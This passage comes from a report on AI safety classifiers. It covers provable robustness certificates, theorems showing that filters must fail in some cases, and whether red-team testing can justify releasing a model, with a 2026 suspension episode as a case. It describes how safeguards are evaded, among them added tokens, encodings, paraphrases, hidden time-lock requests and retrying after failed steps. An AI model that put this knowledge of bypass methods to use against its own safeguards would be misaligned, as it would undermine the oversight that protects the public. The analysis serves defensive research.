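Later work certified a larger share of inputs without widening the set of allowed changes very much. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) certifies 76.45% of film reviews and 90.58% of Yelp reviews against word substitutions. It also reports that interval bound propagation gave no usable result for BERT, a language model far smaller than most current guard models, because the bounds widen exponentially with the number of layers.

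### Certificates against added text

Some attacks leave a harmful request unchanged but add a string of apparently meaningless tokens that makes a classifier or chatbot misjudge it. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presents a defence called erase-and-check, with a guarantee against such additions.

The simplest form of the defence assumes that the extra tokens come at the end of the prompt. It runs a classifier on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on until it has removed *d* tokens. It blocks the prompt if the classifier flags any of these versions.

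Suppose someone adds at most *d* tokens to the end of a request *P*. One of the shortened versions is then exactly *P*, so if the classifier flags *P* alone, the system blocks the longer prompt. This holds for any added tokens, however the attacker found them. The system's detection rate on requests altered this way is therefore at least as high as the classifier's detection rate on the originals.

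The proof doesn't depend on how the classifier works, so unlike interval bounds it applies to a network of any size. Kumar and colleagues tried two classifiers on harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection. Llama 2, prompted to act as a classifier, flagged 92% of the original requests. A fine-tuned version of DistilBERT, a much smaller model, flagged all 120 in its test set. These are also the certified detection rates. Without erase-and-check, the same DistilBERT classifier's detection rate fell to zero when an automated attack added only 12 tokens.

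The certified 100% applies to those 120 requests, and the true rate for similar requests could plausibly be as low as 97.5%. The proof covers every possible addition to a request, but the researchers still have to estimate from a sample how often the classifier recognises the request without the addition.

Allowing for additions in other places quickly becomes expensive. The table shows how many versions of a 50-token message the system has to check.

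| Where the added tokens may be | Most tokens added | Versions to check |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 20 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 20 | 811 |
| Scattered anywhere | 6 | About 18 million |

In Kumar and colleagues' tests on harmless prompts, checking a prompt with DistilBERT took 0.01 seconds with no tokens erased and 28 seconds when the check allowed for six scattered tokens.

Every extra version is also another chance to flag a harmless prompt by mistake. With up to 20 tokens erased from the end, the Llama 2 system still classified 97% of harmless prompts correctly, and the DistilBERT system 98%. ChatGPT generated these prompts, so they may have been easier to classify than real ones. Even so, false positive rates of 2% or 3% are dozens of times higher than the 0.05% rate at which Anthropic's 2026 system flagged queries.

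### Certificates against any small edit

Other certificates allow any kind of edit but limit the number. They use the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) aims to prove that a classifier gives the same label to every text within *k* character edits of a given one. *CERT-ED* (2024) proves a similar property using randomised smoothing, which classifies many randomly altered copies of a text and returns the most common label.

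Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, apply smoothing to jailbreaks by showing a model random selections of the user's tokens and hiding the rest. Suppose the bakery's system judges random selections of five tokens from a 50-token message, and someone replaces three of the 50. The chance that a selection contains none of the three is

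(45 × 44 × 43) / (50 × 49 × 48) ≈ 72%.

The verdict on such a selection cannot change, because the model receives the same tokens as before. The edit can therefore change the verdict on at most 28% of selections. If 90% of selections of the original message led to "block", at least 62% still do, so the majority verdict is still "block".

To get this guarantee, the system has to hide most of the message, which makes the message harder to classify. If it shows 70% of the tokens, a single replaced token appears in 70% of selections, which is enough to overturn any majority. Cheng and colleagues still report a median certified limit of eight tokens at that setting. Their theorem sets a weaker condition than their proof supports, so their figures are unreliable, although the general method is sound.

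Some certificates also rest on assumptions about the attacks. SmoothLLM, an earlier defence, randomly changes characters in a prompt and combines the model's responses. Its certificate assumes that a jailbreak always fails once a certain number of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) finds that success rates fall gradually as more characters change, so it assumes only that the jailbreak fails with at least a stated probability. This guarantee is more realistic, but researchers must estimate that probability from known attacks.

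### Paraphrases and codes outside the certified sets

A small edit can change the meaning of a text completely. Adding four characters, counting the space, turns "recipe for mustard" into "recipe for mustard gas". If a certificate covered all edits of up to four characters to the first phrase, it would prove that the classifier gives both phrases the same verdict, which would be wrong for one of them.

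A translation or a Morse code version keeps the meaning but changes almost every character. Enlarging the certified set to include these would not help, because the set would then include harmless texts too. Any two texts of up to 30 characters are at most 30 edits apart, so a certificate that covered 30 edits around a 30-character request for the recipe would also cover "When do you open?", and the classifier would have to block that too.

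A free paraphrase can change any number of words, and a list of synonyms cannot capture it. The shopping-list version of the recipe request, for example, isn't a word-for-word substitution of the original. Kumar and colleagues' proof also requires the prompt to contain the original request intact, and they leave changes to the request itself to future work.

Codes are easier to handle if the developers know them, because the reasoning behind erase-and-check works for any transformation that a program can exactly reverse. If the bakery's system decodes each message from Morse code and 19 other fixed codes, and checks every result, it provably blocks any request in those codes that the classifier would block in plain text. The guarantee covers only those 20 codes. It doesn't cover translation, because translating a Polish request back into English rarely restores the exact wording.

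A stable verdict can be wrong even inside the certified set. In the bakery's first example, the shopping-list request scored 0.45 and passed at a threshold of 0.80. A certificate that no allowed word swap could raise the score above 0.80 would guarantee that the classifier makes the same mistake on every allowed version. Llama 2 missed 8% of the original requests in Kumar and colleagues' test, and erase-and-check's guarantee doesn't cover those.

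### Moving the proof inside the classifier

*Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) defines harm by example, inside the classifier, to avoid defining it in words. The researchers trained classifiers based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, then gave each one 10,000 toxic texts. For each text, they recorded the list of numbers that the network passes to its final layer. Each list is a point in a space with many dimensions, and the researchers drew a box around these points.

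The final layer scores each point by a weighted sum, as a linear probe does, so the lowest score in the box is at a corner, which is easy to find. If that score is above the threshold, the classifier provably blocks every point in the box, including points that no tester has tried.

All three classifiers failed, both with one large box and with several smaller ones. These failures reflected real errors. Some of the toxic texts used to build the boxes had scores as low as 0.002, so the proof could not have succeeded with those texts inside. In other cases a failure could be harmless, because a point in a box need not correspond to any real text. The researchers could also have found these errors by running the classifiers on the texts.

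A successful proof would also have been limited. For the Llama-based classifier, the single box contained only 23% of the toxic texts that the researchers had held back, so a proof would not have covered the rest. Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that their method verifies only the final layer. It could show that the classifier blocks everything in the box, but not that every paraphrase of a toxic text ends up there, which is what matters for invariance. They also acknowledge that kinds of harm missing from the examples get no certificate.

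They also fitted smooth probability distributions to the points and calculated how much of each distribution the classifier would block: 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT, at the thresholds that best balanced the two kinds of error. Yet on ordinary test data, GPT-2 was the worst of the three at telling toxic texts from harmless ones and Llama was the best, so the percentages may depend heavily on the choice of distribution and threshold. They are also probabilities for points drawn from the fitted distribution, not for texts that people might write.

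### Why no filter can judge every program

These certificates are limited by what researchers have defined and proved so far. Other results show that some guarantees are impossible under certain assumptions. Glukhov and colleagues make an argument about reversible codes that applies to replies of limited length, and they also prove a result about replies that contain computer programs.

Suppose the bakery's assistant can write programs, and a filter has to block exactly those that would print the recipe when run. One such program might run a calculation and print the recipe only if the calculation ends. To classify this program correctly, the filter has to determine whether the calculation ever ends. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, a result known as the undecidability of the halting problem.

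Rice's theorem says that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what the program does has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Glukhov and colleagues apply the theorem to filters, concluding that no filter can classify every program correctly if its behaviour determines whether it is allowed.

The theorem assumes that programs can use unlimited memory. Real computers have finite memory, so a filter could in principle determine what any program on them would do, but this could take impossibly long. Glukhov and colleagues point to antivirus software as evidence that the problem is also hard in practice, especially when a program's author tries to hide what it does. The theorem applies to judgements about what programs do, so by itself it does not show that a filter must fail on ordinary prose.

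### Filters weaker than the model they guard

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* proves results about filters that have less computing power than the model they guard, which is realistic because companies want classifiers to be cheap to run. The results rely on time-lock puzzles, which are cryptographic puzzles that hide a message until someone has done a set amount of computation. They are quick to make but slow to solve, even with many computers working in parallel.

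The main theorem applies to any source of harmless prompts that is varied enough. If time-lock puzzles exist, there is a language model and a second source of prompts that get harmful replies from it, but every filter that runs much faster than the model fails to tell these prompts from the harmless ones. The harmful request is hidden so that only the model has enough time to uncover it.

The paper proves several variations under different assumptions. In the table, a filter is "efficient" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of its input length. This includes any filter a company could realistically use.

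| What the filter reads | Main assumptions | Filters that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Time-lock puzzles exist | Those much faster than the model |
| Prompts | One-way functions exist, and the model shares a secret key with the attacker | All efficient filters |
| Prompts | Public-key encryption exists, and the model has a key pair | All efficient filters |
| Prompts and replies | Time-lock puzzles exist, and harm can depend on something that takes extremely long to compute | All efficient filters, even ones slower than the model |

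Cryptographers widely accept these assumptions about puzzles, functions and encryption, but the assumptions about the model are much less realistic. Each theorem shows that filtering fails for some model, and the model in the proof is built to look for hidden requests and carry them out. Ordinary chatbots are not built this way. A user would normally have to explain how to decode a request, and an input classifier can read that explanation, which is why Anthropic's classifiers treat teaching a cipher as a reason to block.

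The paper concedes that its model is contrived but argues that the result should still worry people who rely on filters. In cryptography, weaknesses that first looked artificial have repeatedly led to real attacks. The paper's example is a flaw in Ethereum contracts that seemed only theoretical until thieves used it to steal over $60 million in 2016. This history is a reason to take the theorem seriously, but it doesn't show that any current chatbot has the weakness.

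### What the impossibility results leave open

All of these theorems are about worst cases. They show that a filter must fail on some program, for some code or with some model, but not how often it fails on the texts people send. Even if all of them apply to a filter, it could still catch every attack attempted in a given year.

The main theorem also does not apply to a filter with as much computing power as the model. The paper argues that developers who had such a filter and trusted it could use it in place of the untrusted model. Running two equally large models would also double the computation. This second objection is weaker for probes, which reuse the guarded model's activations and so add little computation. The paper's conclusion is about filters without access to the model's internals, so it does not rule out probes.

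A system can also refuse whatever it cannot analyse. Rice's theorem rules out a filter that is right about every program, but not one whose only mistake is blocking harmless programs. The bakery's filter could allow only programs without loops or similar constructs, because these always finish and a checker can work out what they do. It would never miss a harmful program, but it would block many useful ones.

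Refusing unreadable text helps against prompts that are visibly encoded, but not in the case the main theorem covers, where disguised prompts look just like harmless ones. A system could try to destroy any hidden message by rewording every prompt before the model sees it. The paper shows that a hidden message can survive this too, if text can be watermarked in a way that withstands the same rewording. It also notes that fully provable watermarks of this kind are still beyond the state of the art.

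The most restrictive option that Glukhov and colleagues discuss is to allow only replies from a list approved in advance. The bakery could write 200 replies, have an employee check each one, and let the assistant only choose among them. This would provide all three parts of a guarantee: a finite set, a property checked for every member, and a short proof that the program sends nothing else. But the assistant could not answer questions the bakery had not foreseen, and the guarantee would cover each reply only by itself. Glukhov and colleagues warn that people can sometimes combine several permitted replies into a forbidden one.

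## Whether tested robustness can stand in for a guarantee

Nobody can yet prove that a classifier blocks every harmful request, so a company that wants to release a capable model has to decide whether test results are enough. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably not possible today for any company. Anthropic and its competitors release models anyway. The argument for doing so has four premises:

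1. The people who test a system are about as capable as the people who would attack it.
2. Serious harm takes many correct answers, so a classifier that misses a few requests can still prevent it.
3. Getting past a classifier makes the main model's answers worse.
4. Other safeguards catch much of what the classifier misses, and developers fix the remaining failures quickly.

If these are true, the risk of serious harm may be low enough to accept. This conclusion is weaker than a formal guarantee because it can hold even if some rewordings change the classifier's verdict, as long as few people find them and fewer still can do much harm with them.

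The argument can still hold if one of its premises is false. For example, even if disguising a request didn't make the answer worse, the risk could stay low because flaws are fixed quickly and attackers need many answers. The premise that testers resemble attackers matters most, because much of the evidence for the other premises comes from testers.

### Testers and attackers

Participants in Sharma and colleagues' bounty got feedback that a real attacker would lack, but some of their 4,720 hours went into a problem that real attackers don't have. The most successful reports worked mostly by fooling the grader, which can earn a payment but is useless to someone who needs correct instructions. The programme also paid out only $95,000 in total, and a well-funded group could spend far more on one attack.

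Testers' skill can matter more than the hours they spend. Cunningham and colleagues cite *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) for the observation that attackers usually find new ways around defences that used to work. Carlini and colleagues recommend adaptive evaluation, in which testers study a defence and design attacks for it instead of running a fixed set of old ones. Bounties are adaptive, but only as far as the participants' abilities allow. Experts with automated tools found universal jailbreaks in Anthropic's two-stage cascade that its bounty had missed. Some participants in the first bounty already used other language models to develop their attacks. Anthropic's automated red teamer now usually does better than its human ones, and future attackers may have similar tools.

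A developer can respond by hiring the best testers available, giving them the best tools and repeating the test when better tools appear. This strengthens the evidence, but the evidence still goes out of date, because a finding that experts need 30 hours to break a system applies only to experts with the tools they have now. The proof behind erase-and-check, by contrast, covers any text added to the end of a prompt, however clever the person or program that wrote it.

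Sharma and colleagues tested a chatbot with questions chosen in advance, which they say leaves open how well the classifiers would work in other kinds of product.

### How many answers an attacker needs

Making a chemical weapon takes a series of steps, and one wrong step can ruin the process. The 0.6% figure from the first bounty is the chance of getting ten fully detailed answers in a row. It understates the attacker's chance of success because a partial answer can be enough.

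The model in the appendix to Sharma and colleagues' paper allows for this. It assumes that an attacker completes a step 95% of the time after a full answer and 50% of the time after an answer with half the detail. Against the classifiers, the attacker gets a full answer 60% of the time and a half-detailed one otherwise. The chance of completing a step is then

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77.

For a process with *N* steps, the chance of success is 0.77^*N* with the classifiers and 0.95^*N* without them. With ten steps, these are about 7% and 60%, so the classifiers reduce the risk by a factor of about eight. With 50 steps, the paper reports a reduction by a factor of about 100,000.

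Sharma and colleagues think the 60% is generous to attackers, but note that people can recover from some mistakes by asking again. The table shows how much this and the model's other assumptions matter for a ten-step process. Each row after the first changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Chance of success with classifiers | Without classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Steps are independent and equally difficult | 7% | 60% |
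| Five steps always get a full answer, and five get one only 20% of the time | 6% | 60% |
| An attack gets full answers at every step (60% chance) or half-detailed ones at every step (40%) | 36% | 60% |
| Only three steps need the model, and the attacker completes each of the others 95% of the time without it | 32% | 60% |
| The attacker notices each failed step and gets one independent second try | 58% | 98% |

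Unequal difficulty helps the defender slightly here, because a few hard steps can stop the whole process, but dependence between the steps helps the attacker much more. In the third row, the average chance of completing a step is still 77%, but an attack that works once works every time, as a universal jailbreak does. The automated test of the chemical-weapons classifiers provides some evidence against dependence this strong, because no single transformation got answers to all ten questions. An attacker could still use different transformations for different steps.

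Letting attackers retry a failed step weakens the argument most, because it reduces the classifiers' benefit from a factor of eight to less than two. But retries help only attackers who can tell that a step has failed, and people without expertise may not find out until much later, or may not know which step went wrong.

A single answer from a model can be enough to enable some harms. Anthropic's draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks lets graders raise the rating when one output is severe enough, such as one that reveals an unknown critical flaw in widely used software. The argument that an attacker needs many steps is therefore much stronger for weapons that someone has to build than for attacks on software.

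### What a disguise costs

Disguises that get past a classifier often make the main model less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested two such disguises on GPQA Diamond. One cut Claude Opus 4's score from 74.2% to 32.3%, and the other cut it to 49%.

Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. The method that lowered the score more therefore left the model with only about 15% of its lead over guessing, while the other left it with about half. This difference is too large to be due to chance on a test of 198 questions.

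A loss of accuracy compounds over several steps. Suppose an attacker needs correct answers to ten questions as hard as those on the test, and the model's chance of getting each one right equals its score. The model gets all ten right about 5% of the time without a disguise, but less than 0.1% of the time with the disguise that lowers accuracy less. Someone without expertise could not easily tell which answers were wrong.

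However, if a third disguise lowered accuracy by only five points, the chance of ten correct answers would be about 2.5%, half the chance without a disguise. An attacker needs only one disguise, and two methods are too few to estimate the smallest loss of accuracy a disguise could cause.

A more capable model may lose less accuracy when it works through a disguise, and its disguised answers may be as good as an older model's plain ones. Developers therefore need to measure this loss again for each new model. Exam scores are also only a rough measure of how much practical help a model could give with a weapon, because a disguise that spoils a long calculation might do little harm to a list of instructions.

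### When safeguards fail together

Suppose the bakery has two safeguards, each of which misses 5% of forbidden requests. If their misses are independent, only 0.25% of the requests get past both. If they always miss the same requests, the second adds nothing and 5% still get through. In general, if each safeguard misses a share *m* of attacks and their misses have correlation ρ, the share that gets past both is

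*m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*).

Even a modest correlation of 0.3 raises the share from 0.25% to about 1.7%, nearly seven times as much.

The formula applies when either safeguard can block a request by itself, which is not the case in Anthropic's two-stage cascade.

Combining a probe with a separate classifier worked better than combining two separate classifiers, and the scores in the first pair were less correlated. This is encouraging, but the correlation between scores across the whole set of attacks can differ from the correlation between misses. The attacks were also recorded beforehand, while someone attacking the live system can look for variations that get past both safeguards at once.

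Safeguards that use different information are more likely to make different mistakes. A classifier judges one conversation, while a monitoring team can look for patterns across many conversations and accounts. Anthropic says in a description of its safeguards for high-risk models that it uses more powerful classifiers offline to look for jailbreaks that its real-time classifiers may have missed. With Fable 5, it also began requiring 30-day retention of customer data so that it can study jailbreaks. Retention reduces customers' privacy, and it cannot take back an answer that a user already has.

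Failed attempts make an attacker easier to detect. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by a security company, uses attacks from public red-teaming competitions. For chemical weapons, it puts the chance that a single attempt succeeds at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If every attempt were independent, getting ten answers would take an average of about 710 attempts on the first model and 175 on the second. A company has a good chance of noticing someone who makes hundreds of requests about chemical weapons, but a much smaller chance of noticing someone who finds one attack that keeps working.

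### Fixing failures quickly

Sharma and colleagues expect further testing to find more weaknesses in their classifiers, and they recommend monitoring for new jailbreaks and responding to them rapidly. Peng, Michael and colleagues studied such responses in *Rapid Response* (2024). They took one example of each of several jailbreak strategies, had a language model generate many similar attacks, and trained an input classifier on them. This is data augmentation applied after a failure. It cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kinds by a factor of more than 240, and that of attacks that differed more from the examples by a factor of more than 15.

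The speed of a fix matters as well as its quality. If serious jailbreaks appear at random, at an average rate of λ per day, and each works for *d* days, then the share of the time when at least one works is

1 − e^(−λ*d*).

If a new jailbreak appears every 60 days, cutting the time to fix each one from two weeks to two days reduces the share of time the system is vulnerable from about 21% to about 3%.

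The *d* days begin when an attacker finds the jailbreak, even if the company hears about it later. Bounty participants report what they find because the company pays them, but an attacker has good reason to keep quiet. Rapid response therefore works best against jailbreaks that spread publicly or that monitors can spot, and worst against those a careful attacker uses without sharing.

Companies do not always act on jailbreak reports either. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, and his co-authors write that AI companies listen to their findings but dispute their severity, set their own timetables for fixes and don't promise to act. They also say that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. A company that has released a model's weights cannot update the copies people have already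 downloaded.

### What a good test result justifies

Developers who rely on tested classifiers do not usually claim they are unbreakable. Cunningham and colleagues call theirs practical and effective safeguards for models in public use, but accept that no defence is perfectly robust. Anthropic says its aim with Fable 5 was to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce, and to detect and stop successful attacks through monitoring. On this view, a good test result is enough to justify releasing a model as long as monitoring continues.

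Independent evaluators tend to draw a more limited conclusion. Alongside its leaderboard, FAR.AI published a minimum standard for safeguards, which *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes as a shared security floor. It includes only defences that some developers already use, so a company that falls short can't easily call it impractical. By late 2025, experts at the UK AI Security Institute had broken every system they tested. If experts can always do this eventually, better safeguards mostly delay attackers, which is valuable if the developer uses the time to find and fix weaknesses.

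A third approach is to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes two kinds for misuse. A developer can argue either that a model lacks the ability to help with serious harm or that safeguards keep attackers from using a dangerous ability. The second argument is the one that needs evidence about classifiers.

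*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025) shows how a developer might turn red-teaming results into an estimate of risk. The developer measures how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards, estimates how many would-be attackers would make that effort, and calculates how much harm they would do. The developer then compares the result with a threshold for acceptable risk.

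The bakery could do the same. Suppose 100 rivals a year try to get the ginger biscuit recipe from its assistant. Ninety-five give up within ten hours, and five are willing to spend 100 hours. Anyone who gets the recipe has a 20% chance of copying the biscuits, and the owners will accept no more than two copies a year. Without a classifier, they should expect 20 copies. If red teamers find that a jailbreak takes 30 hours, only the five determined rivals get through, so the owners should expect one copy and can keep the assistant running.

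Now suppose somebody posts a jailbreak online, and every rival who tries the assistant before the bakery fixes it gets the recipe. If attempts are spread evenly over the year and the fix takes a month, about eight of the other 95 rivals also get through, and the expected number of copies rises to 2.6. If the fix takes a week, it rises to only about 1.4. The assistant meets the owners' standard only with the faster fix, though the classifier is equally robust in both cases. Clymer and colleagues use a reaction time of one month as a placeholder, and say that developers should replace it with a conservative estimate of how long they would need to notice a growing risk and reduce it.

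Dalrymple and colleagues' framework for guaranteed safe AI accepts a proven limit on the probability of failure, but the bakery's estimate would not meet that standard. A proof could confirm the estimate's arithmetic, but not the guesses it relies on about how many rivals there are and how determined they will be.

A proven limit on real-world harm would also need assumptions about attackers, because its world model has to describe them. Stating a number lets other people dispute the assumptions behind it and check whether later events fit. Many companies do not state one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that leading developers' safety frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules about who makes decisions.

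### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed publicly about how serious a jailbreak has to be. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June with classifiers meant to block dangerous cybersecurity work. On 12 June, the government ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 for everyone, and also suspended Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected organisations. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had issued the order, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

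Anthropic traces the order to a report from researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code that showed how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. It found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

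Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change. Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. Anthropic also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

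These technical details come from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that the jailbreak was minor. If its account is right, the episode fits the argument for relying on tests fairly well. Before the release, government and private testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, and the one from Amazon was not universal either. But within three days of the release, outsiders found a failure serious enough for the government to act on. Testers can search for a long time without finding a universal jailbreak and still learn little about how many narrow ones remain.

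The episode is weaker evidence about rapid response. Anthropic had a fix within 18 days, but nobody could use the model during that time, so Anthropic did not have to develop the fix while attackers were exploiting the model. The fix also made the classifier flag harmless coding requests more often. Blocking 99% of uses of a known technique does not establish how well the classifier handles variations on it.

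The two sides had no agreed way to decide whether the jailbreak mattered. Anthropic objected that one narrow jailbreak did not justify withdrawing a product available to hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. This objection is strong because a rule that no jailbreak may exist requires exact invariance, which no company can provide. But if a company decides which failures count only after they happen, its claim that the safeguards work becomes very hard to refute. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent process set out in law.

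The severity scale that Anthropic drafted with its partners is meant to settle such questions in advance. By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak from Amazon added nothing to what existing tools offer, so it would probably have scored in the lowest band. Graders can raise a score that seems to understate the danger, for example because no fix will be available soon, but they cannot lower it.

Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is a sensible way to judge how much harm it adds. But once one company releases a powerful model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of equally capable models add little harm and get low scores, so the standard for everyone depends partly on the least protected model.

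In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a system for rating jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system grades them by the capabilities they add, their scope and how easy they are to deploy, and that it resembles CVSS, which security teams use to score software flaws. Such ratings can help companies decide which jailbreaks to fix first, but governments still have to decide which ones justify withdrawing a model. In August, the White House announced a framework for evaluating the capabilities of frontier models but chose not to publish it, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).
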